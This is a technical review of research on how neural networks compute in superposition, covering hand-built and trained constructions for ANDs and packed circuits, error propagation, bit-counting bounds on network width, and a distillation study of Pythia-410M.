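Rounding restores an exact code, but the features in that code still overlap, so reading one of them again picks up an error of about √(k/n) from the others. Some error of this kind is unavoidable. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that every linear readout is subject to a version of the Welch bound, which is about 1/√n when features far outnumber dimensions. The correcting layer must therefore tolerate errors of that size. Each position adds up the errors of about m/√(kn) features, and for a fixed k the total again stays small only while m is below about n^1.5.

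The theorem has the same limit. It applies to circuits of yes/no gates with m gates in each layer, at most two inputs per gate, and at most k active gates in any layer. A network with about m^(2/3)k² neurons per layer and twice as many layers as the circuit can simulate it, with a small error, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. A network of width n can therefore simulate a sparse network of width about n^1.5, and the depth can be any fixed power of m. Shi and colleagues describe the published argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

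The circuit has to stay sparse at every layer, but repeatedly computing every pairwise AND can quickly increase the number of active features. Ten active features give 45 true ANDs, and pairing those gives 990 in the next layer. The theorem therefore covers only circuits whose gates are chosen to keep activity low.

By a rough estimate, the n^1.5 advantage would appear only in layers much wider than 10,000 positions. With n = 10,000 and k = 4, each feature uses 50 positions and a reading is typically off by 0.02. If there are 5,000 features, each position receives 25 of them, the noise is typically 0.1, and rounding nearly always removes it. If there are 20,000 features, the noise is typically 0.2, about one position in ten rounds to the wrong number, and the readings end up less accurate than they started. At this size the method handles fewer features than there are positions, even before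 counting the eight ReLUs that each position needs.

If a network corrects errors in this way, small changes to its activations should have little effect, and researchers can look for this in language models.

### Random networks already contain the ANDs

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a single layer does not need the carefully designed weights used in the constructions so far. If the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero and the biases are zero, every pairwise AND can be read to within ε once the width is on the order of 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. A version of the result covers inputs in superposition, where the number of features can be as large as any fixed power of n.

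The readout compares two groups of neurons. For a given pair of features, the weights have the same sign in about half of the neurons and opposite signs in the other half. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other features are active. The average activities are then:

| Active features | Same-sign neurons | Opposite-sign neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
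| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When both features are active, a neuron's two weights reinforce each other if they have the same sign and partly cancel if they have opposite signs. Dividing the difference in average output between these two groups of neurons by 0.47 gives the AND. Other active features add noise and shrink this difference, but it is still detectable when averaged over enough neurons.

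This theorem makes the constructions more plausible as a description of real networks, because training normally starts from random weights. The ANDs would already be present at initialization, so gradient descent would only have to adjust later weights to extract the useful ones.

The theorem also weakens the evidence from probes, the linear readouts that researchers often train to detect a property in a network's activations. A probe for "dog in a car" can succeed even on a random layer, so its success doesn't show that the network computes this property for a purpose. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Sam Marks, an AI researcher, could read the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features from language models. A more convincing test is to change the signal for an AND and check whether the later computation changes accordingly.

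### A trained network finds a dense solution

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained a network on the universal AND task to see which solution gradient descent would find. In the main version, 100 features each had their own input, and three were active at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons and a linear readout for all 4,950 pairs. Nearly every AND is 0 on most inputs, so a network could get a low loss by always answering 0. Newgas therefore gave equal total weight in the loss to pairs with neither feature active, pairs with one, and pairs with both.

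The network did not learn the sparse construction. Every neuron had a substantial weight for every feature, and these weights took only two values, roughly 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which features got which. For any one pair, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features active, their activities are:

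| Weights for the two features | Share of neurons | Neither active | First active | Second active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the activities in the top and bottom rows, subtracting those in the middle two rows and multiplying the result by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. The same comparison of same-sign and opposite-sign neurons works in a random network. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern. Training the first layer as well lowered the loss only by a constant factor.

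Other combinations of the four groups give any other yes/no function of the two features. Reading out the XOR takes larger weights than reading out a single feature. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights should therefore usually learn the single feature, even where the XOR is also readable.

Newgas gives two reasons for the dense solution. One is weight decay, a standard part of training that penalises large weights and so favours spreading each computation over many neurons. The other is accuracy. A dense neuron picks up more noise than a sparse one, but the readout can average over all n neurons instead of a small subset. By an approximate calculation, the variance of a reading scales as k²/n in the dense solution and as k/(√n log² m) in the sparse one, so the dense solution is better when k is small compared with √n/log² m.

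That comparison holds only for very large networks. At the size Newgas trained, with m = 100 and n = 1,000, the connection probability in the sparse construction, log² m/√n, is 0.67 with natural logarithms and 1.4 with logarithms to base 2. This formula can't produce a sparse network at that size, so weight decay is the safer explanation for the network Newgas trained.

Once ten or more of the 100 features were active, the network tended to learn cruder solutions than the dense one, especially when it had no more neurons than features. In some runs it output about 0.4 times the sum of the two features, which isn't an AND. In others, training changed only the readout and left the first layer at its random starting weights.

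The setup also allows a large readout, with a separate weight for each combination of neuron and pair, or almost five million weights in the main version. A real network would have to fit the weights for reading ANDs into its next layer, along with everything else that layer does.

### Codes in the signs of the weights

In the universal AND task, an observer outside the network reads the ANDs. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes networks trained to use the ANDs themselves to produce a single answer. One network had 16 neurons and 16 inputs divided into eight pairs. It had to output 1 if both inputs in at least one pair were active, and 0 otherwise.

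Adler and colleagues looked only at whether each weight was positive or negative. Among the neurons that raise the output, the two inputs of a pair had almost identical patterns of signs. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. They call such a set of neurons the pair's code. When both inputs are active, together they overcome the negative bias on all six neurons, and the output rises. This closely resembles the hand-built construction, in which the neurons connected to both features detect their AND.

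The codes overlap: neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four different pairs, so its activity alone can't identify any of them. Inputs 3 and 4 come from different pairs but share neurons 0 and 4, so the output rises slightly when both inputs are active. A neuron that lowers the output cancels this false signal. Its weights for inputs 3 and 4 are both positive, so it responds strongly to them, but its weights for the true pair, inputs 3 and 11, have opposite signs, so it responds much less to that pair.

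The codes are clear enough to recover the task from the first layer's weights alone. For each input, Adler and colleagues looked for the other input whose weights had the most similar pattern across the neurons, ignoring signs. When the network had enough training data to learn the task, this method almost always identified every pair. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe because these codes feed directly into the output.

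The network shared neurons between ANDs even though its 16 neurons could have computed all eight ANDs without sharing. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is more likely to reach an overlapping solution because such solutions vastly outnumber separate ones. Newgas's network likewise used its dense solution even when it had as many neurons as pairs. Shared neurons therefore don't prove that a trained network has too few neurons to compute each AND separately.

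In a harder test, networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons had to detect up to 64 different combinations of four inputs each. Errors began to appear when there were about as many combinations as neurons.

Counting positive weights explains this limit. In a network of n neurons, about half raise the output, and about half of each one's 32 weights are positive, giving about 8n positive weights. Each time a neuron is used in a combination's code, it needs four of these weights, one for each input, so neurons can be used about 2n times in total. With n combinations, each gets two neurons on average, and the networks started to fail when the average fell slightly below two. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks do not really achieve superposition. They add that networks can handle many more combinations when each has only two inputs, because the codes can then overlap more.

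Gradient descent can also find a sparse code much like the hand-built one. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports one in a network that uses 50 neurons to compute a separate ReLU for each of 100 features. The network learned this code only when trained with a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily than the usual squared error does.

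## Fitting many small networks into one

The networks discussed so far share neurons between single functions, such as ANDs. A larger simulated network would also contain computations that run through several layers. In the most literal version of the claim, one host network contains T unrelated small networks, or circuits, each with d neurons per layer, and runs only k of them on any one input. If every circuit had its own neurons, a host with n neurons per layer could hold n/d circuits, so sharing neurons is useful only if it lets the host hold more.

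### Selecting a network with a key

Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, added the weights of many networks together and used a key to select one network. In the simplest version, a key is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each input to a layer. The method multiplies each network's weights by its own key before adding them together. To run a network, the host multiplies the inputs by the same key. The signs cancel for the selected network, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1. For every other network the signs remain random, so most of its contribution averages out.

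Some noise remains. For a neuron whose weights match the input well, the noise is roughly √((T − 1)/n) times the signal, where T is the number of networks and n is the number of inputs to the layer. With 50 networks and 2,048 inputs, it is about 0.15 times the signal.

Cheung and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They made 50 tasks by shuffling the pixels in 50 different ways and trained one network on the tasks in turn. An ordinary network forgets earlier tasks as it learns new ones, and at the end of training its average accuracy on the last ten tasks was 61.8%, compared with 97.6% for a network with keys. Two existing methods for preventing forgetting did only slightly worse than keys, at 97.0% and 97.2%. When each hidden layer had 2,048 neurons, the network with keys did almost as well on the first task after learning the other 49 as it had before.

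The same neurons clearly do different work under different keys, but this is not yet a simulation of a larger network, because the experimenter supplies the key and only one stored network runs at a time. Cheung and colleagues also rely on images varying in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows, which leaves spare room in the weights. They did not work out how many networks fit. In another test with slowly rotating images, they changed the key at every training step, so the host had to store 1,000 networks instead of ten. Accuracy fell, although each network also had much less training.

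### Giving each neuron several copies

A more general construction runs several circuits at once without a separate key. *Comp-In-Sup*, an index of online posts about computation in superposition, lists a first version of this construction from October 2024 and a corrected version from June 2025.

The first version resembles the shared construction for ANDs. It copies each neuron of a circuit onto several random host neurons, and the readout averages the copies. If two active circuits share a host neuron, they interfere with each other there, but their other copies are mostly unaffected. The circuits pass their results to the next layer through a shared vector, in which each circuit has its own random directions.

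The error calculation for this version was correct for one layer but failed for several. The neurons of inactive circuits are at zero, but their weights are still part of the host, and these weights pick up stray signals from the active circuits and pass them on. If nothing blocks this noise, each layer multiplies it by about √(Td/n), where Td is the number of simulated neurons per layer and n is the number of host neurons per layer. Sharing is only worthwhile when Td exceeds n, so the unblocked noise always grows. With ten times as many simulated neurons as host neurons, it grows 3.2-fold per layer and 100-fold in four layers.

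The corrected version removes the shared vector and places the circuits more carefully:

1. It divides each host layer into d blocks of n/d neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second neuron into the second block, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit are often active together, and this prevents them from sharing a host neuron.
2. It gives each circuit neuron S copies, evenly spaced within the block. The spacing varies between circuits so that any two share at most one host neuron per block. With S = 3, for example, one circuit could use neurons 0, 5 and 10, and another could use 0, 7 and 14.
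3. To get from one layer to the next, it averages the copies of each circuit neuron, applies the circuit's own weights, and sends each result to all S copies in the next layer.
4. It shuffles the placements at every layer, so that circuits that share neurons in one layer rarely do so in the next. Without this step, noise would keep returning to the circuits it came from.

Step 3 requires no extra layers. Averaging, weighting and copying are all linear, so the host can combine them into one weight table:

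W = Σₜ Eₜ wₜ Uₜ

For circuit t, Uₜ averages the copies, wₜ holds the circuit's weights, and Eₜ writes the results to the copies in the next layer. The host's ReLUs then act on the sum over all circuits.

Averaging over copies limits the error from any one overlap. With S = 6 copies, if another active circuit adds 1 to one of them, the average changes by 1/6. In the worst case, all the other active circuits overlap with the same circuit, so S has to be well above k.

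### Inactive circuits must ignore noise

The copies don't stop noise from growing with depth. To stop it, the corrected version relies on the assumption that inactive circuits ignore small noise. A neuron that computes ReLU(x − 0.2) does this because it outputs 0 for any noise up to 0.2, whereas one that computes ReLU(x) passes on all positive noise. Under this assumption, a host neuron that serves only inactive circuits stays at zero and blocks small noise.

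The calculation makes three other assumptions. The number of active circuits must be much smaller than n/d, all the neurons of an inactive circuit must be at zero, and the weights of different circuits must be unrelated, since similar weights could make many small errors add up in the same direction. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025), a later test of the construction, adds that an active circuit must not amplify its own errors. Otherwise even tiny errors would overwhelm the signal in a deep enough circuit.

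### Where the errors come from

Overlap error occurs when an active circuit's signal leaks into another circuit's readout through a shared neuron. Within a block, two circuits share a neuron with probability about S²d/n, and the readout then picks up 1/S of the signal. The average squared error from one active circuit is therefore (S²d/n) × (1/S²) = d/n. With k active circuits, the typical error in an inactive one is √(kd/n). S cancels out, so extra copies make very large errors less likely but don't reduce the typical error.

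Propagation error is the noise a layer receives from the previous layer. It is the largest of the three errors, but it appears only from layer 2 onwards.

Wrong activation, where interference turns a host neuron on or off when it shouldn't, adds almost nothing to the total. To turn off a neuron that should output 0.3, the interference must be at least 0.3 in size, so the lost signal is no larger than the interference already counted. If a neuron is 0.3 below its threshold, only the interference beyond 0.3 reaches its output.

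Suppose a host with 1,000 neurons per layer contains 1,000 circuits of width 10, and only one circuit is active. Whoever builds the host can choose where the inputs go, so the active circuit computes its first layer correctly. However, its signal leaks into the circuits that share its neurons. The typical error in an inactive circuit is √(10/1,000), or 0.1.

In layer 2, the weights of the inactive circuits pass this noise on to their next host neurons. Most of those neurons stay at zero and block it. Some also serve the active circuit, whose signal pushes them above their thresholds, so they let the noise through. The active circuit receives noise from all the circuits it shares neurons with, which multiplies the typical error by √(Td/n), or 3.2, and brings it to 0.32. In general, the resulting error is √(kT) × d/n.

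Each further layer adds a similar amount of new, largely independent noise, so the error grows only with the square root of the number of layers and reaches about 0.63 in layer 5. Noise in the inactive circuits doesn't build up, because their thresholds remove it at every layer.

An experiment with a single computing layer therefore misses the largest error. The trained networks in the earlier sections have this limitation, including the one in which Newgas found that every neuron took part in every AND. Preliminary training runs by one of the researchers behind the corrected construction suggest depth could change this result. With one computing layer, her networks also spread each circuit over many neurons. When she added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper layer, each circuit used only a few neurons. Every connection that carries a signal can also carry noise, so a circuit with fewer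 connections picks up less noise.

### Many more neurons, but no more weights

For the typical error to stay below the signal, T must be smaller than n²/(kd²). It is harder to guarantee that every circuit works on every input. There are up to about Tᵏ combinations of active circuits, and some of them will be unlucky. Allowing for the worst of them adds another factor of k and a logarithm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is

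T ≈ n²/(k²d²)

For n = 1,000, d = 10 and k = 1, this gives 10,000 circuits, whereas only 100 would fit without sharing. A host layer of 1,000 neurons would then simulate 100,000. With three circuits active at once, the limit falls to about 1,100 circuits, or 11,000 simulated neurons.

The simulated network has 100 times as many neurons as the host but the same number of weights. A circuit of width 10 has 10 × 10 = 100 weights per layer, so 10,000 circuits have one million. The host also has 1,000 × 1,000 = one million.

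Sharing helps because separate circuits waste most of the host's weights. If 100 circuits each had their own ten neurons, they would use 10,000 of the host's one million weights. The other 990,000 would connect neurons of different circuits and would all be zero. The shared construction puts these weights to use. The circuits still can't have more weights in total than the host, because the host's weights have to contain all the information that distinguishes one unrelated circuit from another.

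The simulated network has n/(k²d) times as many neurons as the host. The benefit is therefore largest for narrow circuits and disappears quickly as more of them are active at once. In the example, it is gone with ten active circuits. The limit on storage alone is much higher, because the number of features a layer can represent grows exponentially with its width.

The figure of 10,000 circuits is also a ceiling at which the noise is as large as the signal. The error formula gives the following values for one active circuit in layer 2:

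| Circuits sharing neurons | Simulated neurons | Typical error, for a signal of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1.00 |

If the error must stay at 0.1, a host of this width gains nothing from sharing neurons, because it could run 100 circuits on separate neurons with no error. A wider host, with 10,000 neurons per layer, can run 10,000 circuits at the same error, ten times as many as would fit on separate neurons.

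The placement rule limits the number of circuits further. Two circuits can share at most one host neuron per block, so no pair of neurons in a block can belong to both. A block of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs, and a circuit neuron with six copies uses 15 of them, so at most 330 circuits fit. Even with two copies per neuron, the limit is 4,950.

### An exact method for one active circuit

*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) fits the full n²/d² circuits with no error, provided exactly one is active. The host again has n/d blocks, but each block now has d neurons and holds a whole circuit's activity at once. With n = 1,000 and d = 10, there are 100 blocks, and each of the 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs of blocks represents one circuit.

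Suppose the input selects the circuit for blocks 3 and 8. The host starts with the circuit's data in block 3 and labels for both blocks. The label for block 8 sends a large negative signal to every other block in the next layer, so only block 8 can be active there. The 10 × 10 weights from block 3 to block 8 apply the circuit's first layer, and the label for block 3 supplies that layer's biases. The data then go back from block 8 to block 3 through another set of weights, which apply the circuit's second layer. The data keep moving between the two blocks until the circuit has finished.

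The extra neurons come from using each neuron in 100 circuits. At each layer, the million weights between the blocks form 10,000 squares of 100 weights, and each square belongs to only one circuit.

The labels add to the network's width. Gibson shortens one of them to a binary number, which leaves a total width of 1,107 in this example. Loading and unloading the data takes two extra layers. He tested an earlier version with longer labels on 16,384 random circuits of width 8. Its host layer simulated 131,072 neurons using 1,024 neurons plus 256 for the labels. The test covered only one layer, but the output has the same format as the input, so further layers can repeat the step.

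The labels work like the keys Cheung and colleagues used, except that they are part of the input. A real network would have to work out for itself which circuit to run. Later commenters on the post also described a loophole. Whoever designs the input code can put information about the circuits into it, so the host does not have to store everything. One reader suggested considering only circuits that are very deep compared with the host's width, but called this "a hacky fix".

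The method doesn't extend directly to several active circuits, because each label turns off every block except one. Gibson nevertheless prefers exact constructions. Networks can greatly amplify small errors, so a formula that ignores constants may be a poor guide to how many circuits fit in a host of a given size.

### A hand-built test with several active circuits

In *Rotations in Superposition*, the researchers built and ran the noisy construction with a host of 1,000 neurons per layer. The host contained 557 circuits of width 4, the most their placement method could fit, with six copies of each circuit neuron. It was therefore simulating 2,228 neurons per layer, slightly more than twice its own number.

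Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, five times in a row. Two of its four neurons hold the vector and the other two hold a switch, α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is not. The switch is necessary because rotation alone would pass on small amounts of noise without shrinking them. With the switch off, the circuit outputs zero unless the noise is large.

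The switch must also survive several layers of noise, so each layer recalculates it as

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

This is 0 for any α up to 0.25 and 1 for any α of 0.75 or more. The simpler formula ReLU(2α − 1) also maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it doubles any error in an active switch. A value of 0.98 would become 0.96 in the next layer and 0.92 in the one after.

The rotation circuits all use the same weights for their switches, which breaks the construction's assumption that the circuits' weights are unrelated. To solve this, the researchers split each circuit's weights into the average across all circuits and the circuit's deviation from that average. They placed the deviations as before and gave the average its own table, with small negative weights that cancel the stray signals on average.

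The vectors have length 1 and average to zero, so always guessing zero gives an error of 1. The table gives the number of successive rotations, out of five, for which the host's error was below 1.

| Circuits active at once | Typical error below 1 | Every circuit's error below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The host soon failed to beat even this guess, which is a low standard. The circuits together had only 8,912 weights per layer, less than 1% of the host's million, so the host was far below the limit set by its number of weights. That limit would allow 62,500 circuits of this width with one active at a time.

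The errors started close to the predicted size and then grew much faster than predicted. For one active circuit, the formula in *Rotations in Superposition* gives a typical error of about 0.17 at the fifth rotation, but the measured error was at least 1. The formula assumes that neurons serving only inactive circuits stay at zero. In the test, some noise exceeded 0.25 and began to turn on the switches of inactive circuits. The newly active neurons let more noise through, which activated more neurons, a feedback loop the researchers call a "seizure".

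In a comment on the post, one of them wrote that the construction works when T(d/n)² is below 0.004. For a host with 1,000 neurons and circuits of width 4, that means fewer than 250 circuits, and 250 would fit without sharing neurons. If the same threshold held for 10,000 neurons, the host could run almost 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 on separate neurons. She said the networks she could run on her laptop were too small to leave much room for superposition.

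Error correction might keep the computation stable for longer, but it would need extra layers. It also works only for values from a fixed list, so it could restore a switch to 0 or 1 but not a rotated vector, unless the circuits allowed only certain angles. For this task, the host could also store the switches at the start and copy them from layer to layer, since the same circuits stay active throughout. The researchers chose not to do this because, in a real network, the results of one layer may determine which circuits the next layer needs.

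### What this suggests about language models

If independent circuits take up so much of a network, it is unclear how language models remember so many facts. *Rotations in Superposition* offers two speculative explanations. Looking up a fact may take only a few layers, so errors have little chance to build up. Many facts also share an answer. Paris is both the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France, so a model could use the same neurons for both facts without needing to separate the two circuits. The simulated network would then be smaller than the number of facts suggests. Researchers are still studying how efficiently a network can memorise, and *Comp-In-Sup* lists a July 2026 challenge to write the weights for such a network by hand.

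Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers behind the rotation test, has also looked for separate circuits in trained models by splitting their weights into simple pieces that each read one direction and write to another. In very early results on models such as GPT-2 Small, he rarely found more pieces than there were neurons in a layer. He expects much wider models to have more circuits per neuron, but doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight.

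## How many functions a network of a given size can compute

Hand-built networks show what some hosts can do, but a limit on all hosts has to cover every possible design, including those nobody has tried. Adler and Shavit derive such a limit in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* by counting the bits in a network's weights. The packed circuits of the previous section were subject to a similar limit, since together they could not have more weights than their host.

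### Counting the bits in the weights

Suppose an architecture takes 1,000 yes/no features and has 1,000 outputs, and its designer wants to make each output compute the AND of any chosen pair of features by changing only the weights. There are 499,500 pairs, so the number of ordered lists of 1,000 different pairs is 499,500 × 499,499 × … × 498,501, or about 2 to the power 18,900.

A network with fixed weights computes only one list, so each list needs a different setting of the weights. The weights must have at least as many possible settings as there are lists, which requires about 18,900 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 2,400 weights, or one 49 × 49 matrix.

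Adler and Shavit prove this by using the network to send messages. Alice and Bob agree on a table that pairs each 18,900-bit message with its own list of ANDs. To send a message, Alice looks up its list and gives Bob the weights of a network that computes it. Bob runs the network on every input, works out the list and looks up the message. If the weights usually took fewer bits than the message, Alice and Bob could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible. At most about one list in 500,000 can have a description 20 or more bits shorter than its message. The proof works for any nonlinear function and any connections between neurons.

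About 8,500 of the 18,900 bits specify the order of the outputs. If the network can output the ANDs in any order, about 10,400 bits remain.

The bound also holds when the network makes some errors, but the proof requires carefully chosen test inputs. Only 0.2% of the inputs with two active features make any of the 1,000 ANDs true, so a network that always outputs 0 is right on the other 99.8%. Adler and Shavit therefore fix the ANDs, vary only their order, and test the network on 1,000 inputs that each make exactly one AND true. Even if the network fails on 10% of these inputs, at least 800! orderings differ enough that the errors can't make one look like another. Distinguishing them takes about 6,600 bits, compared with 8,500 for a network that makes no errors.

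In general, being able to compute any ordered list of m' ANDs takes on the order of m' log m' bits, for any fixed error rate below one half. If the network may output the ANDs in any order and make errors, the proven bound is weaker, on the order of m' bits.

### From bits to neurons

Connecting two layers of n neurons each takes n² weights, so if the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, the total number of bits grows as n². Ignoring constant factors, a network then needs at least about √(m' log m') neurons per layer to compute m' functions, and a network with n neurons per layer can compute at most about n²/log n functions.

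For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of 8-bit weights holds 8 million bits. With a million input features, identifying one pair of them takes about 39 bits, so the matrix can specify at most about 206,000 ANDs. More layers or more precise weights would raise this number, because the limit comes from the number of bits in the weights, not the number of neurons.

The limit on how many features a layer can store is much higher, and it grows exponentially with n when the number of active features is fixed. Doubling n therefore roughly squares this limit, but only about quadruples the number of ANDs the layer can compute.

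The difference arises because activations describe one input at a time. Identifying two active features among a million takes 39 bits. The weights have to specify which pair of features each output depends on, including outputs that are 0 on the current input. For a million ANDs, that takes 39 million bits.

### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any list of m' ANDs with about √m' log m' neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers. For a million ANDs, ignoring constant factors, this is 20,000 neurons, while the lower bound is about 4,500 and separate neurons would take a million. It works in three steps:

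1. Each input feature adds 1 to its own small random set of positions in a vector of n numbers. Averaging those positions recovers the feature, with a small error.
2. Each AND gets a random set of about log m' neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel. Both features of the pair connect to these neurons, which detect the AND with the same weights and bias as in the all-pairs construction.
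3. The network averages each channel, writes the results into a new vector of n numbers, and rounds each number to 0 or 1.

The linear steps again merge into the weight matrices. Rounding removes the errors, so any number of these networks can follow one another. The overlapping codes that Adler and colleagues found in small trained networks are output channels of this kind.

A feature that appears in many ANDs belongs to many channels and so connects to a large share of the neurons. The construction therefore treats features differently depending on how many outputs they affect. In the example with a million ANDs, the threshold is m'^(1/4), or about 32 ANDs per feature.

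If both features of a pair are below this threshold, the construction uses output channels. A feature in 32 ANDs connects to about 640 of the 20,000 neurons, and two such features share about 20 neurons by chance. The false signals from these neurons spread over many channels, and the averaging and rounding remove them.

If both features in an AND appear in more than 32 ANDs, each gets one random set of about 640 neurons for all its ANDs, and the network reads the AND from the roughly 20 neurons that the two sets share. The all-pairs AND construction works the same way. This method would be too noisy for a million features, but a million ANDs have only two million inputs in total, so at most about 63,000 features can appear in more than 32 of them.

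If only one of the two features is above the threshold, the other connects only to neurons in that feature's set. This fails for a feature in more than √m' ANDs (here 1,000), because too many of its partners would share the same neurons. Such features get separate positions in the input vector. If two of them are active together, an extra neuron detects this and shuts off this part of the network, while another part computes their AND.

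All this assumes that at most two features are active. To allow k active features, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the network and divide the features among them at random, so that every pair of active features appears in at least one copy without any other active feature. This multiplies the width by about k2ᵏ log m. With ten active features out of a million, the factor is about 200,000, and giving each AND its own neuron would take far fewer neurons.

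### Why the all-pairs network can be narrower

The all-pairs AND network seems to break the lower bound. When its inputs are in superposition, its width grows as √m, roughly the fourth root of the number of ANDs, while the lower bound grows slightly faster than the square root of that number.

The bound doesn't apply because the all-pairs network computes a list of functions fixed in advance, and no bits are needed to specify that list.

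The network doesn't need any bits to encode the order of its outputs either, because each AND has its own readout outside the network. To get 1,000 particular ANDs in a particular order from the earlier network of 10,000 neurons, an observer has to choose 1,000 readouts, which have ten million weights in total, far more than the 2,400 the counting argument requires. If a later layer uses the ANDs, its input weights have to encode the same choice, and the bound applies to both layers together.

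The readout's small errors don't explain the gap. Shi and colleagues point out that a threshold corrects any error smaller than one half.

### What the bound means for compression

Engineers shrink models by storing weights with fewer bits, by deleting weights, or by distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Adler and Shavit say their result limits all three methods. A compressed architecture that can still compute any list in the family needs at least as many bits as the bound requires.

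But a trained model computes only one function, and that function may have a short description. The theorem holds for almost all lists in a family, which doesn't establish that it holds for any particular list. Applying it to a language model would require evidence that the model's functions are about as arbitrary as a random list of ANDs.

Adler and Shavit suggest one way to get such evidence. If training the same architecture on different random shuffles of a text always produced clearly different functions, the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits for a text of r words. They don't prove that training behaves this way, and a student that imitates a model trained on ordinary text might need far fewer bits.

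The bound doesn't set a minimum width for a student either, since a narrower student can make up the bits with more layers.

### How many errors are acceptable

The required width also depends on what counts as success. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for a vector that stores m features in random directions, with k of them active. As in the earlier calculation, each AND has its own output unit with a threshold, and n is the width of the stored vector only.

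The table below compares the requirement that the expected number of wrong outputs approach zero with the requirement that all outputs be right on almost every input. The threshold is either fixed at 1.5 or tuned. The third column gives the required width when log k is tiny compared with log m, using natural logarithms. The last column applies the full formulas to 10 active features out of a million, but it is only a rough guide because the formulas become exact only for large k.

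| Requirement | Threshold | Width for extremely sparse features | Width for k = 10, m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors near zero | 1.5 | 16k log m | 2,580 |
| Expected number of errors near zero | Tuned | 4k log m | 1,520 |
| No errors on almost every input | 1.5 | 8k log m | 2,190 |
| No errors on almost every input | Tuned | 2k log m | 1,370 |

The largest width is eight times the smallest in the extreme case, but less than twice in the example. But the constants matter a lot at a fixed width, because the number of features a vector can handle grows exponentially with n/k. In the extremely sparse case, replacing the tuned threshold with 1.5 reduces that number to its fourth root, for example from a trillion to a thousand.

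Keeping the expected number of errors low takes more width because errors come in clusters. Every AND that involves "car" uses the same reading of the car feature. On a rare input where this reading is much too high, the ANDs of "car" with many inactive features are all wrong at once. Such inputs barely change the chance that a random input has no errors, but they can account for most of the average number of errors. In one simulation with 1,024 active features out of about 10⁴⁸, all 4,096 sampled inputs had no errors, yet the exact calculation gave an average of about 3,000 errors per input.

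Average accuracy is a much weaker requirement than either of these. Li and colleagues tested the tuned threshold with 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, near the smallest width at which it works. About 85% of inputs produced at least one wrong AND, and the expected number of wrong ANDs was 427. But the share of wrong outputs was only 7 × 10⁻²², because almost all of the ANDs are 0 and easy to get right. This share approaches zero as long as n is much larger than k, however many features there are. A network can therefore have a low average loss on an AND task and still make errors on most inputs, unless the loss gives extra weight to the rarer cases, as Newgas's did.

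The strictest requirement is to be right on every input, including inputs that someone picks after seeing the feature directions. With the threshold at 1.5, meeting this requirement takes a width on the order of k² log m.

These figures are specific to random directions. Li and colleagues also describe a nonlinear code that makes every pairwise AND readable from only 2k numbers, though it uses very large coefficients and tolerates little noise.

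### What narrower language models lose

In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) distilled Pythia-410M, an open language model of width 1,024, into students of five widths. The loss measures how far a student's predictions are from the teacher's and is 0 when they match exactly.

| Student's width | Parameters (millions) | Loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 | 1.320 |
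| 256 | 45 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 | 0.586 |

Sarkar and Deka attribute the losses of narrow students to a lack of storage. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions, and counted about 28,700 features in one of the teacher's layers. They used the compressed-sensing ceiling given earlier to estimate that each dimension can store about 27 features, so the narrowest student would keep only the 3,446 most important ones.

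The experiment is weak evidence for that explanation. The student as wide as the teacher should have almost no loss, but its loss is 0.586. Sarkar and Deka treat this as a baseline unrelated to width, and they fit a scale factor to convert the rest of the prediction into units of loss. The fitted prediction follows the data closely, but there are only five data points. The narrowest student also has less than a twentieth of the teacher's parameters, so it may lack both the room to store the teacher's features and the weights to compute its functions.

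Some broad information survived even at width 128. Simple probes could still detect six properties, such as whether a text was French or legal, and their accuracy differed from the teacher's by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Sarkar and Deka suggest that the loss comes from thousands of finer features.

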